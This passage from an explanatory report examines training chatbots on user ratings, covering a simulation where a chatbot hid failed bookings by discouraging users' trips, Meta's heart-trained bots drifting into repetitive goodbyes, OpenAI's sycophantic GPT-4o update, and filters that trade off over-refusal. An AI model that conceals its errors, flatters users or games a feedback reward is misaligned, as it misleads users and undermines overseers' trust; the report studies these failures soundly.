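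In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot started talking users out of their plans instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such bad weather. Users would discover a false confirmation when they tried to check in, but they might never realise that the chatbot had discouraged them to avoid admitting an error. The filter missed much of this behaviour even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it counted as deception.

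The filters failed for a different reason in the therapy and politics settings. GPT-4o-mini recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by training on the borderline ones that remained. If a little sympathy for a user's urge is regularly rewarded more than caution, training pushes the chatbot towards more sympathy, and it can become far more sympathetic than in any example that passed the filter. The same filter might work better as a check on finished answers before users see them, at least where the harm is obvious.

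### How far the simulation carries over

Because language models gave the ratings, the simulation shows what a chatbot can learn from bad feedback but not how often real people give it. Williams and colleagues argue that a chatbot could learn harmful behavior even if only a small minority of users rewarded it, and the thumbs data from Claude make such a minority plausible. Some people might also reward harmful answers on purpose. But accepting an answer that reinforces a suspicion is very different from giving a thumbs-up to advice on stealing medication, and nobody has shown that 2% of real users would reward such advice.

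Some of the settings also rewarded bad behaviour unusually well. The booking tool always failed, and people who took up a risky habit had a good time and then rated the chatbot more generously. Labelling only the most extreme conversations may have had a similar effect. If all users are pooled, a group that makes up 2% of conversations could supply up to 32% of the thumbs-up, provided it gives the highest ratings. Real ratings could be just as skewed, though, because so few people give them.

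A chatbot with a memory may store a lot of information about vulnerable users, even if no profile labels them gullible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, without any further training. So models already adjust their answers to information about the user, and training on ratings could increase this tendency.

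The main model was small, but this seems a less serious objection because harmful behaviour also increased in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Today's leading chatbots are far more capable, and might be better at both recognising harm and identifying users who would reward it.

A bigger difference is that the simulated developer optimized for user ratings alone, while Meta combined its heart predictor with scores for helpfulness and safety. This should reduce the reward for extreme behaviour, but a deployed model can still become overly flattering, as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 did.

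The later paper *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses similar advice and politics settings and reports that safety training can reduce or increase harmful behaviour, depending on the setting's design. The researchers had a model score how much each message in the advice setting seemed to seek validation, then had Claude rewrite messages so that the user sounded more decided and less open to advice. This work bears on one of the main doubts about the original simulation, which is how much its results depend on the way its users were written.

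Williams and colleagues also cite some evidence from real people. In a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators into approving wrong answers to factual and coding questions. These evaluators were not users rating their own conversations, and the stakes were lower.

### Approval now and approval later

People rate an answer based on what they know at the time. A traveller who gives a thumbs-up to a false booking confirmation would withdraw it after learning at check-in that the booking doesn't exist. Someone who calls a drafted message to an ex-partner "perfect" may change their mind once the reply arrives. A company could catch some of these cases by asking users to rate the answer again a week later.

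Asking for a rating later wouldn't help if the user still believes what the chatbot told her. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair". In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, approval had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. A user who thinks she got a neutral second opinion has little reason to change her rating.

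A chatbot should sometimes comfort a user or agree with her. A woman whose father has just died might ask whether she should have visited him more often. A list of the weekends she missed would be accurate but cruel. She may need to hear that her guilt is a normal part of grief, and if she gives that answer a thumbs-up, the rating is a good guide to its quality. People may also have sound reasons for letting a chatbot decide something or write a difficult message. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that the high ratings it found could reflect a lasting wish to defer to someone else. It adds that when a user is in acute crisis, her immediate safety should come before her independence.

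A chatbot can be warm without taking the user's side. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues gave half the participants replies in the tone of a close friend and the other half replies in a neutral, machine-like tone. The tone had no significant effect on how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends or how they rated the quality of the reply. These outcomes depended instead on whether the reply took their side. Making a chatbot less friendly would therefore probably do little to fix the problem.

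Supporting users without endorsing false beliefs is harder in a long conversation with someone in distress. A reply such as "that sounds terrifying" can comfort one person but confirm another's delusion. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve people's well-being, describes conversations in which users were frightened by what they thought was happening to them. Relatives who later read the transcripts said the users had taken ordinary supportive phrases as part of the evidence that their fears were true.

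It is also unclear how much lasting good supportive chatbots do. *Who's in Charge?* cites two randomised trials of sustained conversations with AI, one on relationships between people and AI and the other on personal advice from AI. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit for well-being, though this doesn't settle whether warmth helps a grieving user on a bad evening.

The grieving daughter and the gambling pharmacist could both give a sympathetic reply the same thumbs-up. To train on only one of those ratings, a company would have to judge whether each user's belief or plan deserved support, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did before counting agreement as a fault.

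## What happened when Meta and OpenAI trained chatbots on user reactions?

Companies rarely explain how they use ratings in training, but Meta and OpenAI have both described cases where something went wrong. Meta ran a controlled experiment with heart reactions in Meta AI. It also described a failed release of its AI characters, though annotators' judgements rather than users' reactions drove that release. OpenAI added thumbs ratings to the training of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the updated model within days.

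### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues first had to choose which of Meta AI users' reactions to train on, a choice they admit often begins with "vibes". They wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, easy to read as praise, and linked to long-term satisfaction.

Hearts met the last requirement best. As mentioned earlier, users whose first-day share of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. All three figures adjust for factors such as the number of prompts sent.

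Ten percentage points is a very large difference when only 0.1% of messages get a heart. Even if hearts themselves made people stay, and the same relationship held for small changes, moving the average from 0.1% to 0.13% would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. The correlation suggests that hearts come from satisfied people, but it gives almost no reason to expect that a chatbot that gets more hearts will keep more users.

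### What the heart model learned

Meta built its user-signal model from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and trained it on the million examples described earlier. Of these, 10% had a heart and the rest were labelled 0. For each example, the model received up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message and the answer.

Han and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 conversations that took place after the last training example. It would score an answer with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. The two answers come from different conversations, so some of that success may come from recognising cheerful users rather than good answers.

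The score correlated only weakly with length (0.10). It distinguished poorly between factual and false answers, although some users had given hearts to factual answers they apparently thought were correct. The highest-scoring answers were warm and emotional, and were often farewells. Han and colleagues concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

The researchers also used a lightweight safety classifier to remove the examples that caused the model's bias against valid refusals, but the bias barely shrank. They then gave up on heavy filtering, partly to avoid introducing new biases, and relied on a separate safety reward to restrain the chatbot. Filtering may have done so little because it can delete hearts that users gave to harmful answers but can't easily add the hearts that good refusals never received.

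The model predicted hearts very well, though. Han and colleagues had ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, then averaged the model's scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version had produced in an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions. With only ten versions, the true correlation is uncertain, but a standard calculation gives a range of about 0.80 to 0.99.

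Han and colleagues suggest using the score, along with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, to block releases that would lower the rate of hearts. They warn that slower outcomes, such as whether users come back, are much harder to predict. Meta also had not trained any of those ten versions to collect hearts, and a score that forecasts well for such chatbots can become less reliable once a chatbot is trained to raise it.

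### The three-way test

Meta then trained three chatbots from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, changing only the weight on the heart score, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. It randomly assigned users to one of the three, and each chatbot answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
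| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to prompts designed to elicit them | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger increase in hearts is well supported, with a 95% interval of 19% to 37%. The smaller increase, 9.7%, has an interval of 0.7% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta assigned users to groups rather than individual prompts, so one person who gives hearts freely can add many of them to the same group. A corrected interval for the smaller increase might include zero.

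The heart score rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the hearts did. That could be an early sign of overoptimization, but it could also be chance, since both figures fall inside the intervals.

Han and colleagues give the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would leave the ranking of answers unchanged but turn the 16% into 2%. The gap between two scores is more informative. If the 0.25 gap applied evenly to all prompts, the Bradley-Terry formula implies that annotators would prefer the answer from the chatbot with no weight on hearts about 56% of the time. For the 0.07 gap, the figure is 52%. The chatbot with the heavier weight on hearts was therefore noticeably less helpful by annotators' standards, but far from useless.

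### Where the extra hearts came from

The chatbot's tone changed most visibly. When a user expressed thanks, the original chatbot wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while the heart-trained one wished them a day of joy, love and positivity and told them to keep smiling. A separate sentiment-measuring program confirmed the shift, and the researchers noticed more exclamation marks. Answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which had supplied many of the hearts in the training data.

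The chatbots also became more likely to wrap up conversations. One replied to a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. The version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when users typed gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked follow-up questions, such as whether the user needed anything else, about half as often as the original.

Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only at the heavier weight, where the goodbyes became repetitive. But the lighter weight nearly tripled the share of answers containing "bye" and halved the follow-up questions. That version is free of reward hacking only if saying "bye" more often counts as harmless until it becomes absurd.

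The goodbyes account for little of the 28% increase in hearts. Messages with "bye" were only twice as likely as average to get a heart, so raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% should increase total hearts by only about 2%. Blocking the word "bye" would remove the most embarrassing behavior but leave most of the incentive in place.

Shorter conversations could have contributed more, because Meta counted hearts per message. Suppose one conversation in a hundred ends with a heart and conversations last ten messages, which gives one heart per 1,000 messages. If the chatbot stops asking questions and conversations shrink to eight messages, the rate rises to one per 800, a 25% increase, even though users are no happier. Han and colleagues don't report how long conversations in the test were or how many users came back, so it's impossible to say how much of the 28% arose this way. They do acknowledge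 that this kind of reward hacking may trade long-term engagement for short-term approval.

### Balancing several rewards

Meta's results depend on how much the heart score counted relative to the others. The simplest way to combine rewards is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_k r_k$$

Each $r$ is the score from one reward model, and each $w$ is the weight the developer gives it. Suppose a user types "hi", and the chatbot can either ask what she needs or wish her a lovely evening and say goodbye. Helpfulness has a weight of 0.7, as it did at Meta, and the scores are invented:

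| | Helpfulness | Hearts | Total with hearts at 0.1 | Total with hearts at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what she needs | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Says goodbye | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The reply that asks a question scores higher at a weight of 0.1, but at 0.3 the goodbye scores higher because its hearts outweigh its unhelpfulness. The switch happens at about 0.23, and a developer choosing between 0.1 and 0.3 couldn't tell from those two numbers that it lies between them. This is why Han and colleagues tried several weights and compared the results.

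A weight's effect also depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. If the heart scores were spread twice as widely, a weight of 0.15 would have the same effect as 0.3 does here. A company that replaces one of its reward models can therefore shift the balance between them without changing any weights.

Unlike in this example, Meta gave each reward model its own set of prompts. The helpfulness model scored replies to instructions and reasoning questions, the safety model scored replies to adversarial requests, and the hearts model scored replies to ordinary user traffic. Han and colleagues separated the prompts because each reward model was more reliable on the kind it had trained on. The weights set how much each of the three tasks counted. The drawback was that the helpfulness model did not score the reply when a "hi" came up in the hearts task, so it could limit the farewells only indirectly,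 through what the chatbot had learned on other prompts. That may be why the repeated goodbyes appeared mostly when users had written something vague, since training on clear instructions and reasoning questions had taught the chatbot little about answering such messages.

To fix this, Han and colleagues propose that the chatbot still train to collect hearts, but only with answers that score high enough for helpfulness. In the example, a minimum score of 1.5 rules out the goodbye, however many hearts it would attract. A farewell to someone who is actually leaving should pass, since it is a reasonable reply.

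They had not tested this, and it may be harder than it sounds. Meta's character team found that long conversations got low scores regardless of difficulty, so scores for different prompts are not always comparable, and a single minimum could be too strict for some conversations and too lax for others. A constraint also stops only responses that the helpfulness model scores as unhelpful. If annotators slightly prefer flattering answers, those answers would easily meet the minimum.

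### Version 12 of Meta's characters

Nie and colleagues trained the main reward model for Meta's AI characters on annotators' judgements of which of two replies was more engaging, not on users' thumbs ratings. The failure of version 12, released in November 2024, is therefore not an example of thumbs ratings misleading a chatbot, but it shaped how Meta used those ratings.

Before each release, the team had the reward model compare the new version's replies with the old version's on the same prompts. The new version's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won, so 50% means no change. The team calculated it for conversations with real users and for internal ones, in which contractors, researchers and content specialists talked to the characters. After release, a week-long A/B test measured the breadth of engagement, which is how regularly the average user was active during the week,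 and its depth, which is how much people used the characters if they used them at all.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

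Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic of any release, yet people used it slightly less than the previous version. This fall in depth was barely statistically significant, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, but the result was still clearly disappointing compared with versions 11 and 13.

Nie and colleagues blame overfitting, arguing that training had pushed the chatbot towards replies whose high scores from the reward model were unreliable. Their accuracy tests make this plausible. A reward model trained on annotations up to 18 October 2024 picked the preferred reply in 72% of pairs from its newest batch, but in only 56% of pairs from the batch collected a month later. On conversations that annotators held live with the characters, accuracy fell from 64% to 51%, barely better than chance. Annotators' choices are noisy, so no model could get close to 100%, but the reward model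 trained on data up to October evidently predicted November's preferences poorly.

In a separate A/B test, training the chatbot on prompts from conversations with its latest version produced 10.6% more depth than training it on prompts from conversations with older versions.

After version 12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The results in the table give this rule little support. Versions 11 and 14 both had win rates above 65% on user traffic, and they were among the most successful releases. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, but version 14's win rate was 68.1%. A high win rate can mean either that a chatbot has improved a lot or that it produces replies the reward model overrates.

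The gap between the two win rates looks more useful as a warning. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for the other versions in the table. Nie and colleagues also treat a large gap as a warning sign, but one failure isn't enough to show how large a gap is dangerous.

"Failure" here means that people chatted less. If version 12 had flattered users into talking longer, it would have passed the same A/B test.

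### Why thumbs only helped to rank answers

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict five user reactions: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, written feedback, and continuing the conversation within ten minutes. Only the models for thumbs-up and continuing performed consistently enough to use. The team still judged both unsuitable for reinforcement learning, because of the four biases described earlier and because version 12 had gone wrong even with a reward built from curated annotations, which are less noisy than thumbs.

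It therefore used the two models as extra scores when ranking candidate answers for the chatbot to imitate. Ranking is safer because existing models write the candidates. If the thumbs model overrates compliments, it can rank a complimentary candidate too highly, but it can't add a more extreme one. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes new answers after every update, so the same error can make its answers a little more complimentary each round.

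However, ranking is safe only in moderation. Meta AI's heart experiment also picked the best of four answers, but it still produced the farewells because it repeated the process over roughly 10,000 training steps. For the characters, Meta rebuilt the set of ranked answers only once per version, and it ranked them using both the thumbs score and the annotator-trained reward.

Nie and colleagues credit this approach with keeping win rates below 70%. They report no A/B test of the characters with and without the thumbs scores, so it is unclear whether the scores improved anything.

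### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT directly in reinforcement learning. By its own count, it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. For each one, it tested many small changes separately and then combined them. The April 2025 update included changes to how the model used memory, fresher training data and a new reward based on these ratings.

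| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release was complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | It began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | It published a detailed account |

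According to that account from OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a milder example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. A user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Fortune reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on the Tuesday that the company had finished removing the update for free users.

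OpenAI had evidence against the update before releasing it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and that employees set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI, however, acknowledges earlier discussions of sycophancy in GPT-4o but says that testers did not explicitly flag it this time and that some were more worried about tone and style.

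The candidate model's scores on OpenAI's standard tests were generally good, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it each day. OpenAI released the model because of these results and later called that the wrong decision.

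The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good thumbs ratings, so getting them showed that the training had worked, much as the extra hearts did at Meta, but not whether people were rating the right thing. A better check would have been a measure that wasn't part of the reward, such as how often the model endorsed a false claim.

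### What OpenAI established and what it believed

There is little reason to doubt OpenAI's account of what it put into the update, what its tests showed and what its testers told it, since it knows these facts directly. Its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its early assessment was that each change "may have played a part", and it "believed" that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also wrote that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen individual cases where information stored in memory about a user made sycophancy worse, but no evidence of a general effect.

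OpenAI's explanation fits a weighted sum of rewards. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward and one other change each favour the flattering answer by 0.6. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.4, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. A team that tested each change separately would see the frank answer win every time. But OpenAI's account doesn't include the weights or any results for models trained with and without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't check whether anything like this happened.

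In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI put more of the blame on ratings, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also described thumbs ratings as part of how it normally teaches its models, whereas in the later account it called the thumbs reward an addition. OpenAI may have previously used thumbs ratings in some other way, but it doesn't explain how in either post.

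The journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer causal conclusion than the one OpenAI published. They write that OpenAI's teams examined the components of the update and found that the problem came from giving too much weight to conversations that users liked. This may reflect a later and better internal investigation, but they don't describe an experiment that isolated the effect.

Altman complained that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version, which OpenAI had just restored. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't have caused the sycophancy in the March version.

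OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers shown side by side, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced at length in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). ChatGPT showed users these pairs millions of times a day, and the method was known inside the company as "local user preference optimization". People involved in the training told the Journal that early versions trained heavily on such signals hardly improved at science or reasoning but did much better than expected on LM Arena, the comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Some staff warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe. These accounts come from unnamed employees, and they concern comparisons between answers rather than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

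The update's role in more serious harm is also uncertain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. The April update was live for less than a week, so people whose cases lasted weeks or months must have been using other versions for most of that time.

### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as sycophancy as a possible reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to testers' impressions. In its first post, the company promised to revise how it collected and used ratings so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

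OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback, but didn't describe the change. It said OpenAI was also working on better ways to measure whether ChatGPT was useful over the long term, not just whether people liked an answer at the time. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign of usefulness.

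Return visits are a doubtful safeguard against flattery. The April candidate had done well on this measure, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more willing to return to a chatbot that had taken their side. A user may return every day because the chatbot gives her useful help or because it always agrees with her.

OpenAI also faced strong commercial pressure. When it replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August, many users complained that the new model was cold, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI set a goal in an internal memo of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

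*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that in early December 2025, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", including one-click feedback. He believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from the engagement they brought. One person who had worked on the model described the earlier gain in daily users as a "wow" bump. In the longer text that Low reproduces, OpenAI says it adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and a spokeswoman says the company balances it with expert review, safety systems and testing. None of these statements gives the weight of the feedback or cites an experiment showing that the new balance works.

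### Which change caused what

Only Meta AI's test isolates the effect of a user-feedback reward, because its three chatbots differed only in the weight given to that reward. However, Meta appears to have trained only one chatbot at each weight, so differences between them could be due to chance. Hearts and goodbyes both rose with each increase in the weight, and helpfulness fell, so chance is an unlikely explanation for those changes. Unsafe answers rose by about the same amount at both higher weights, so the link between hearts and safety is less certain.

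The A/B test of the characters compared version 12 with an earlier release, and Meta typically changed the training data, prompts and reward model between versions. The test therefore shows that version 12 was less engaging, but not why. The explanation that it overfitted the reward model is a reasonable inference from the win rates.

OpenAI could test whether the thumbs reward was necessary for GPT-4o's sycophancy by retraining the April model without that reward and keeping everything else the same. To test whether the reward was enough to cause the sycophancy, the company would also need to add it alone to the March version. Testing every combination of the three changes that OpenAI named would take eight models. Measuring the results would require a sycophancy test, which the company lacked when it released the update.

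## Can unreliable ratings be filtered out?

A company can check its feedback before training on it and discard or correct whatever it doesn't trust. But an unfair thumbs-down looks exactly like a fair one, so the company has to compare the rating with something else, such as a rule about what chatbots should refuse, another person's opinion, or the same user's other ratings. The choice of comparison determines which errors a filter can find.

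### Complaints about correct refusals

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model called WildReward on what WildChat users wrote after each answer. They first removed conversations that are hard to judge from the text alone, such as those involving images or web searches. Then gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI language model, sorted the users' next messages into five levels of satisfaction:

| Level | Example from the instructions | Label |
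|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "This is wrong." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
| Neutral or unclear | "Okay, next question." | None |
| Positive engagement | "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

The researchers told the model to choose "neutral" unless the evidence was strong. But when a user's message was unclear, they also let the model look at the answer and mark a good one as positive engagement or a poor one as a rejection. Some labels therefore reflect the model's opinion rather than the user's, and there may be many of them. In the researchers' first sample, about one in 18 clear reactions was positive, while their figures for the final dataset imply nearly three in ten.

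Part of that increase comes from the next step, in which the researchers relabelled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a message with positive feedback no more than two turns away. If a user is pleased with one answer and continues on the same topic, the neighbouring answers were probably good too. This step added 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%. The evidence for the rule is thin, since the researchers checked only 20 examples, 90% of which supported it.

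Finally, the researchers used gpt-oss-120b to check the rejections and corrections for complaints about justified refusals. It counted a complaint as unjustified if the chatbot had refused and the request was harmful. This led to 572 corrections. The researchers then dropped the remaining neutral messages, which left about 186,000 examples.

The four labels have an order, but the steps between them aren't necessarily equal. Peng and colleagues therefore used ordinal regression, which minimises this loss:

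$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big(I_k \log P(y>k \mid x) + (1-I_k)\log\big(1-P(y>k \mid x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation and the answer, $y$ is the label, and $I_k$ is 1 if $y$ is greater than $k$ and 0 otherwise. This is the cross-entropy loss for single ratings, applied to three yes-or-no questions: whether the label is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is

$$R(x) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(y>k \mid x)$$

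Suppose the model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 on these three questions. The reward is the expected label, 2.6. If the user corrected an error, the label is 2 and the right answers are yes, no and no. The penalty is then 1.13, and most of it comes from the 0.6 on the second question.

The larger, 8-billion-parameter version of WildReward scored lower on RewardBench than most of the reward models it was compared with. But it scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore length and style, compared with 62.8% for the best of the others. Training on ten times as many users, with the same amount of data, also gave consistently better results. Filtered comments can produce a useful reward model, though gpt-oss-120b's own judgement of the answers may account for some of its performance.

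### The price of 572 corrections

Peng and colleagues retrained the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version without some of these steps. They tested it on harmful prompts, where it should prefer a refusal, and on harmless ones, where it should prefer a helpful answer.

| Training data | Accuracy on harmful prompts | Accuracy on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| No refusal check | 28.5% | 97.0% |
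| No recovered positives | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Neither | 39.7% | 95.5% |

The refusal check changed only 0.3% of the labels. It probably had such a large effect because little else in the data favored refusals.

Peng and colleagues stress the gain on harmful prompts, but accuracy on harmless ones fell from 97% to 72%. A reward model that always preferred answering would score 0% on harmful prompts and 100% on harmless ones, and one that always preferred refusing would score the reverse. The corrections partly pushed the model from the first extreme towards the second, but they also seem to have made it better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width, a push towards refusing alone would have cut accuracy on harmless prompts to about 50%, not 72%.

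The value of the corrections depends on how common harmful prompts are and how much damage each kind of mistake does. If 1% of 10,000 prompts were harmful, corrections at these rates would fix about 62 judgements on harmful prompts and spoil 2,475 on harmless ones, or about 40 for each one fixed. If all mistakes were equally bad, the corrections would do more good than harm only when more than 29% of prompts were harmful.

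That calculation is too pessimistic for ordinary use. Accuracy on chat, maths and coding prompts hardly changed, so the extra mistakes seem to be mostly on the safety test's harmless prompts. They are most likely to harm people with a good reason to ask about a sensitive subject, such as a nurse who needs to know what dose of a drug is dangerous. A developer might get a better balance by giving the 572 examples less weight or adding examples of good answers to sensitive but harmless questions.

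The recovered positives were unrelated to refusals, yet adding them raised accuracy on harmful prompts by 22 points with the refusal check and lowered it by 11 points without it. Safety scores may therefore change a lot with small changes in the data. A safety filter doesn't always have this much effect, since Han and colleagues barely reduced their heart model's bias against valid refusals by filtering.

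### Personal requests

A complaint can be fair and still be a poor guide to answering other people. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. A chatbot trained on that correction might start leaving cheese out of everyone's pasta recipes.

To find such cases, the researchers took negative feedback from a public collection of conversations. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash each complaint with its conversation and asked whether the feedback should apply to every future user with the same question. Complaints about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems or missing crucial information counted as relevant, while matters of taste and requests that depended on the user's own situation did not.

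The model kept 47.9% of the complaints. A human reviewer checked 165 of its verdicts and marked 86.1% as correct, 7.3% as incorrect and 6.7% as too unfamiliar to judge. If the unfamiliar cases are excluded, the reviewer agreed with about 92% of the verdicts. But the reviewer saw the model's verdict and reasoning before deciding, which probably made agreement more likely. The researchers don't say whether the model's mistakes were mostly personal requests it kept or useful complaints it discarded.

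The filter tries to separate taste from quality by looking at one complaint and its conversation at a time. Its instructions give "Make it shorter" as an example of a subjective request. But if half the people who ask a question want a shorter answer, the answer is probably too long, and the filter will discard all the requests that show this. A company could avoid the problem by grouping similar questions and counting how often the same request comes up before treating it as a matter of taste.

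The filter also depends on the language model recognising a valid complaint. In their main experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that LLM judges often failed to prefer an answer that had fixed the user's problem. Feedback is especially valuable when it identifies an error the model can't detect, but such a filter may be especially likely to discard it.

The filter can't evaluate a bare thumbs-down, because the rating doesn't show what the user wanted changed. But the refusal check requires only the request and the answer, so a company could apply it to ordinary ratings.

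### Do annotators need to agree?

When several people judge the same answers, a company can keep only the cases where they agree. Nie and colleagues tested this for Meta's AI characters. Three annotators independently chose the more engaging of two replies, and the researchers trained reward models on three versions of the results: only the pairs with a unanimous choice, every label including the conflicting ones, or one randomly chosen label per pair. They then measured accuracy against random single labels and against unanimous ones. These are the results for the kind of reward model that scores each reply separately:

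| Training labels | Accuracy on random single labels | Accuracy on unanimous labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training on unanimous labels was no better than training on one random label per pair. A second kind of reward model, which reads both replies together, scored almost the same with either, at 72.9% for unanimous labels and 72.5% for random ones. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, and the unanimous set also had fewer pairs to learn from. For this task, a company with a fixed budget would probably do better to label three times as many pairs once each.

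Agreement mattered much more for the test. Training seemed to achieve almost nothing when judged against random single labels, but accuracy rose by about four percentage points when judged against unanimous labels. Errors in test labels shrink the measured size of a real improvement, just as wrong taps shrink the measured gap between two answers. Unanimous pairs are probably easier too, so the higher scores don't show that the reward models can judge close calls.

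Nie and colleagues warn that whether a reply is engaging depends on taste, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. If three people disagree about a drug dose, at least one of them is wrong, whereas they can reasonably disagree about which joke is funnier.

Users' ratings would be hard to filter this way because usually only one person sees a given answer. A company could still train on noisy thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then check the resulting model on a small set of answers that several careful people have judged.

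### Trolls and careless raters

Some people give wrong feedback on purpose. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, an early study from Meta, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated this with a program that learned to classify messages as safe or unsafe. Each simulated user labelled about ten messages. Half the users were honest, and the other half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

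To find the trolls, the researchers repeatedly trained a classifier on part of the data and compared its predictions with the labels on the rest. They could then delete the labels that didn't match the predictions, delete everything from users whose labels failed to match too often, or do both.

| Filter | Errors with trolls | Errors with careless users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 16% |
| Delete suspicious labels | 19% | 8% |
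| Delete suspicious users | 23% | 13% |
| Delete both | 12% | 8% |
| Perfect knowledge of the wrong labels | 8% | 6% |

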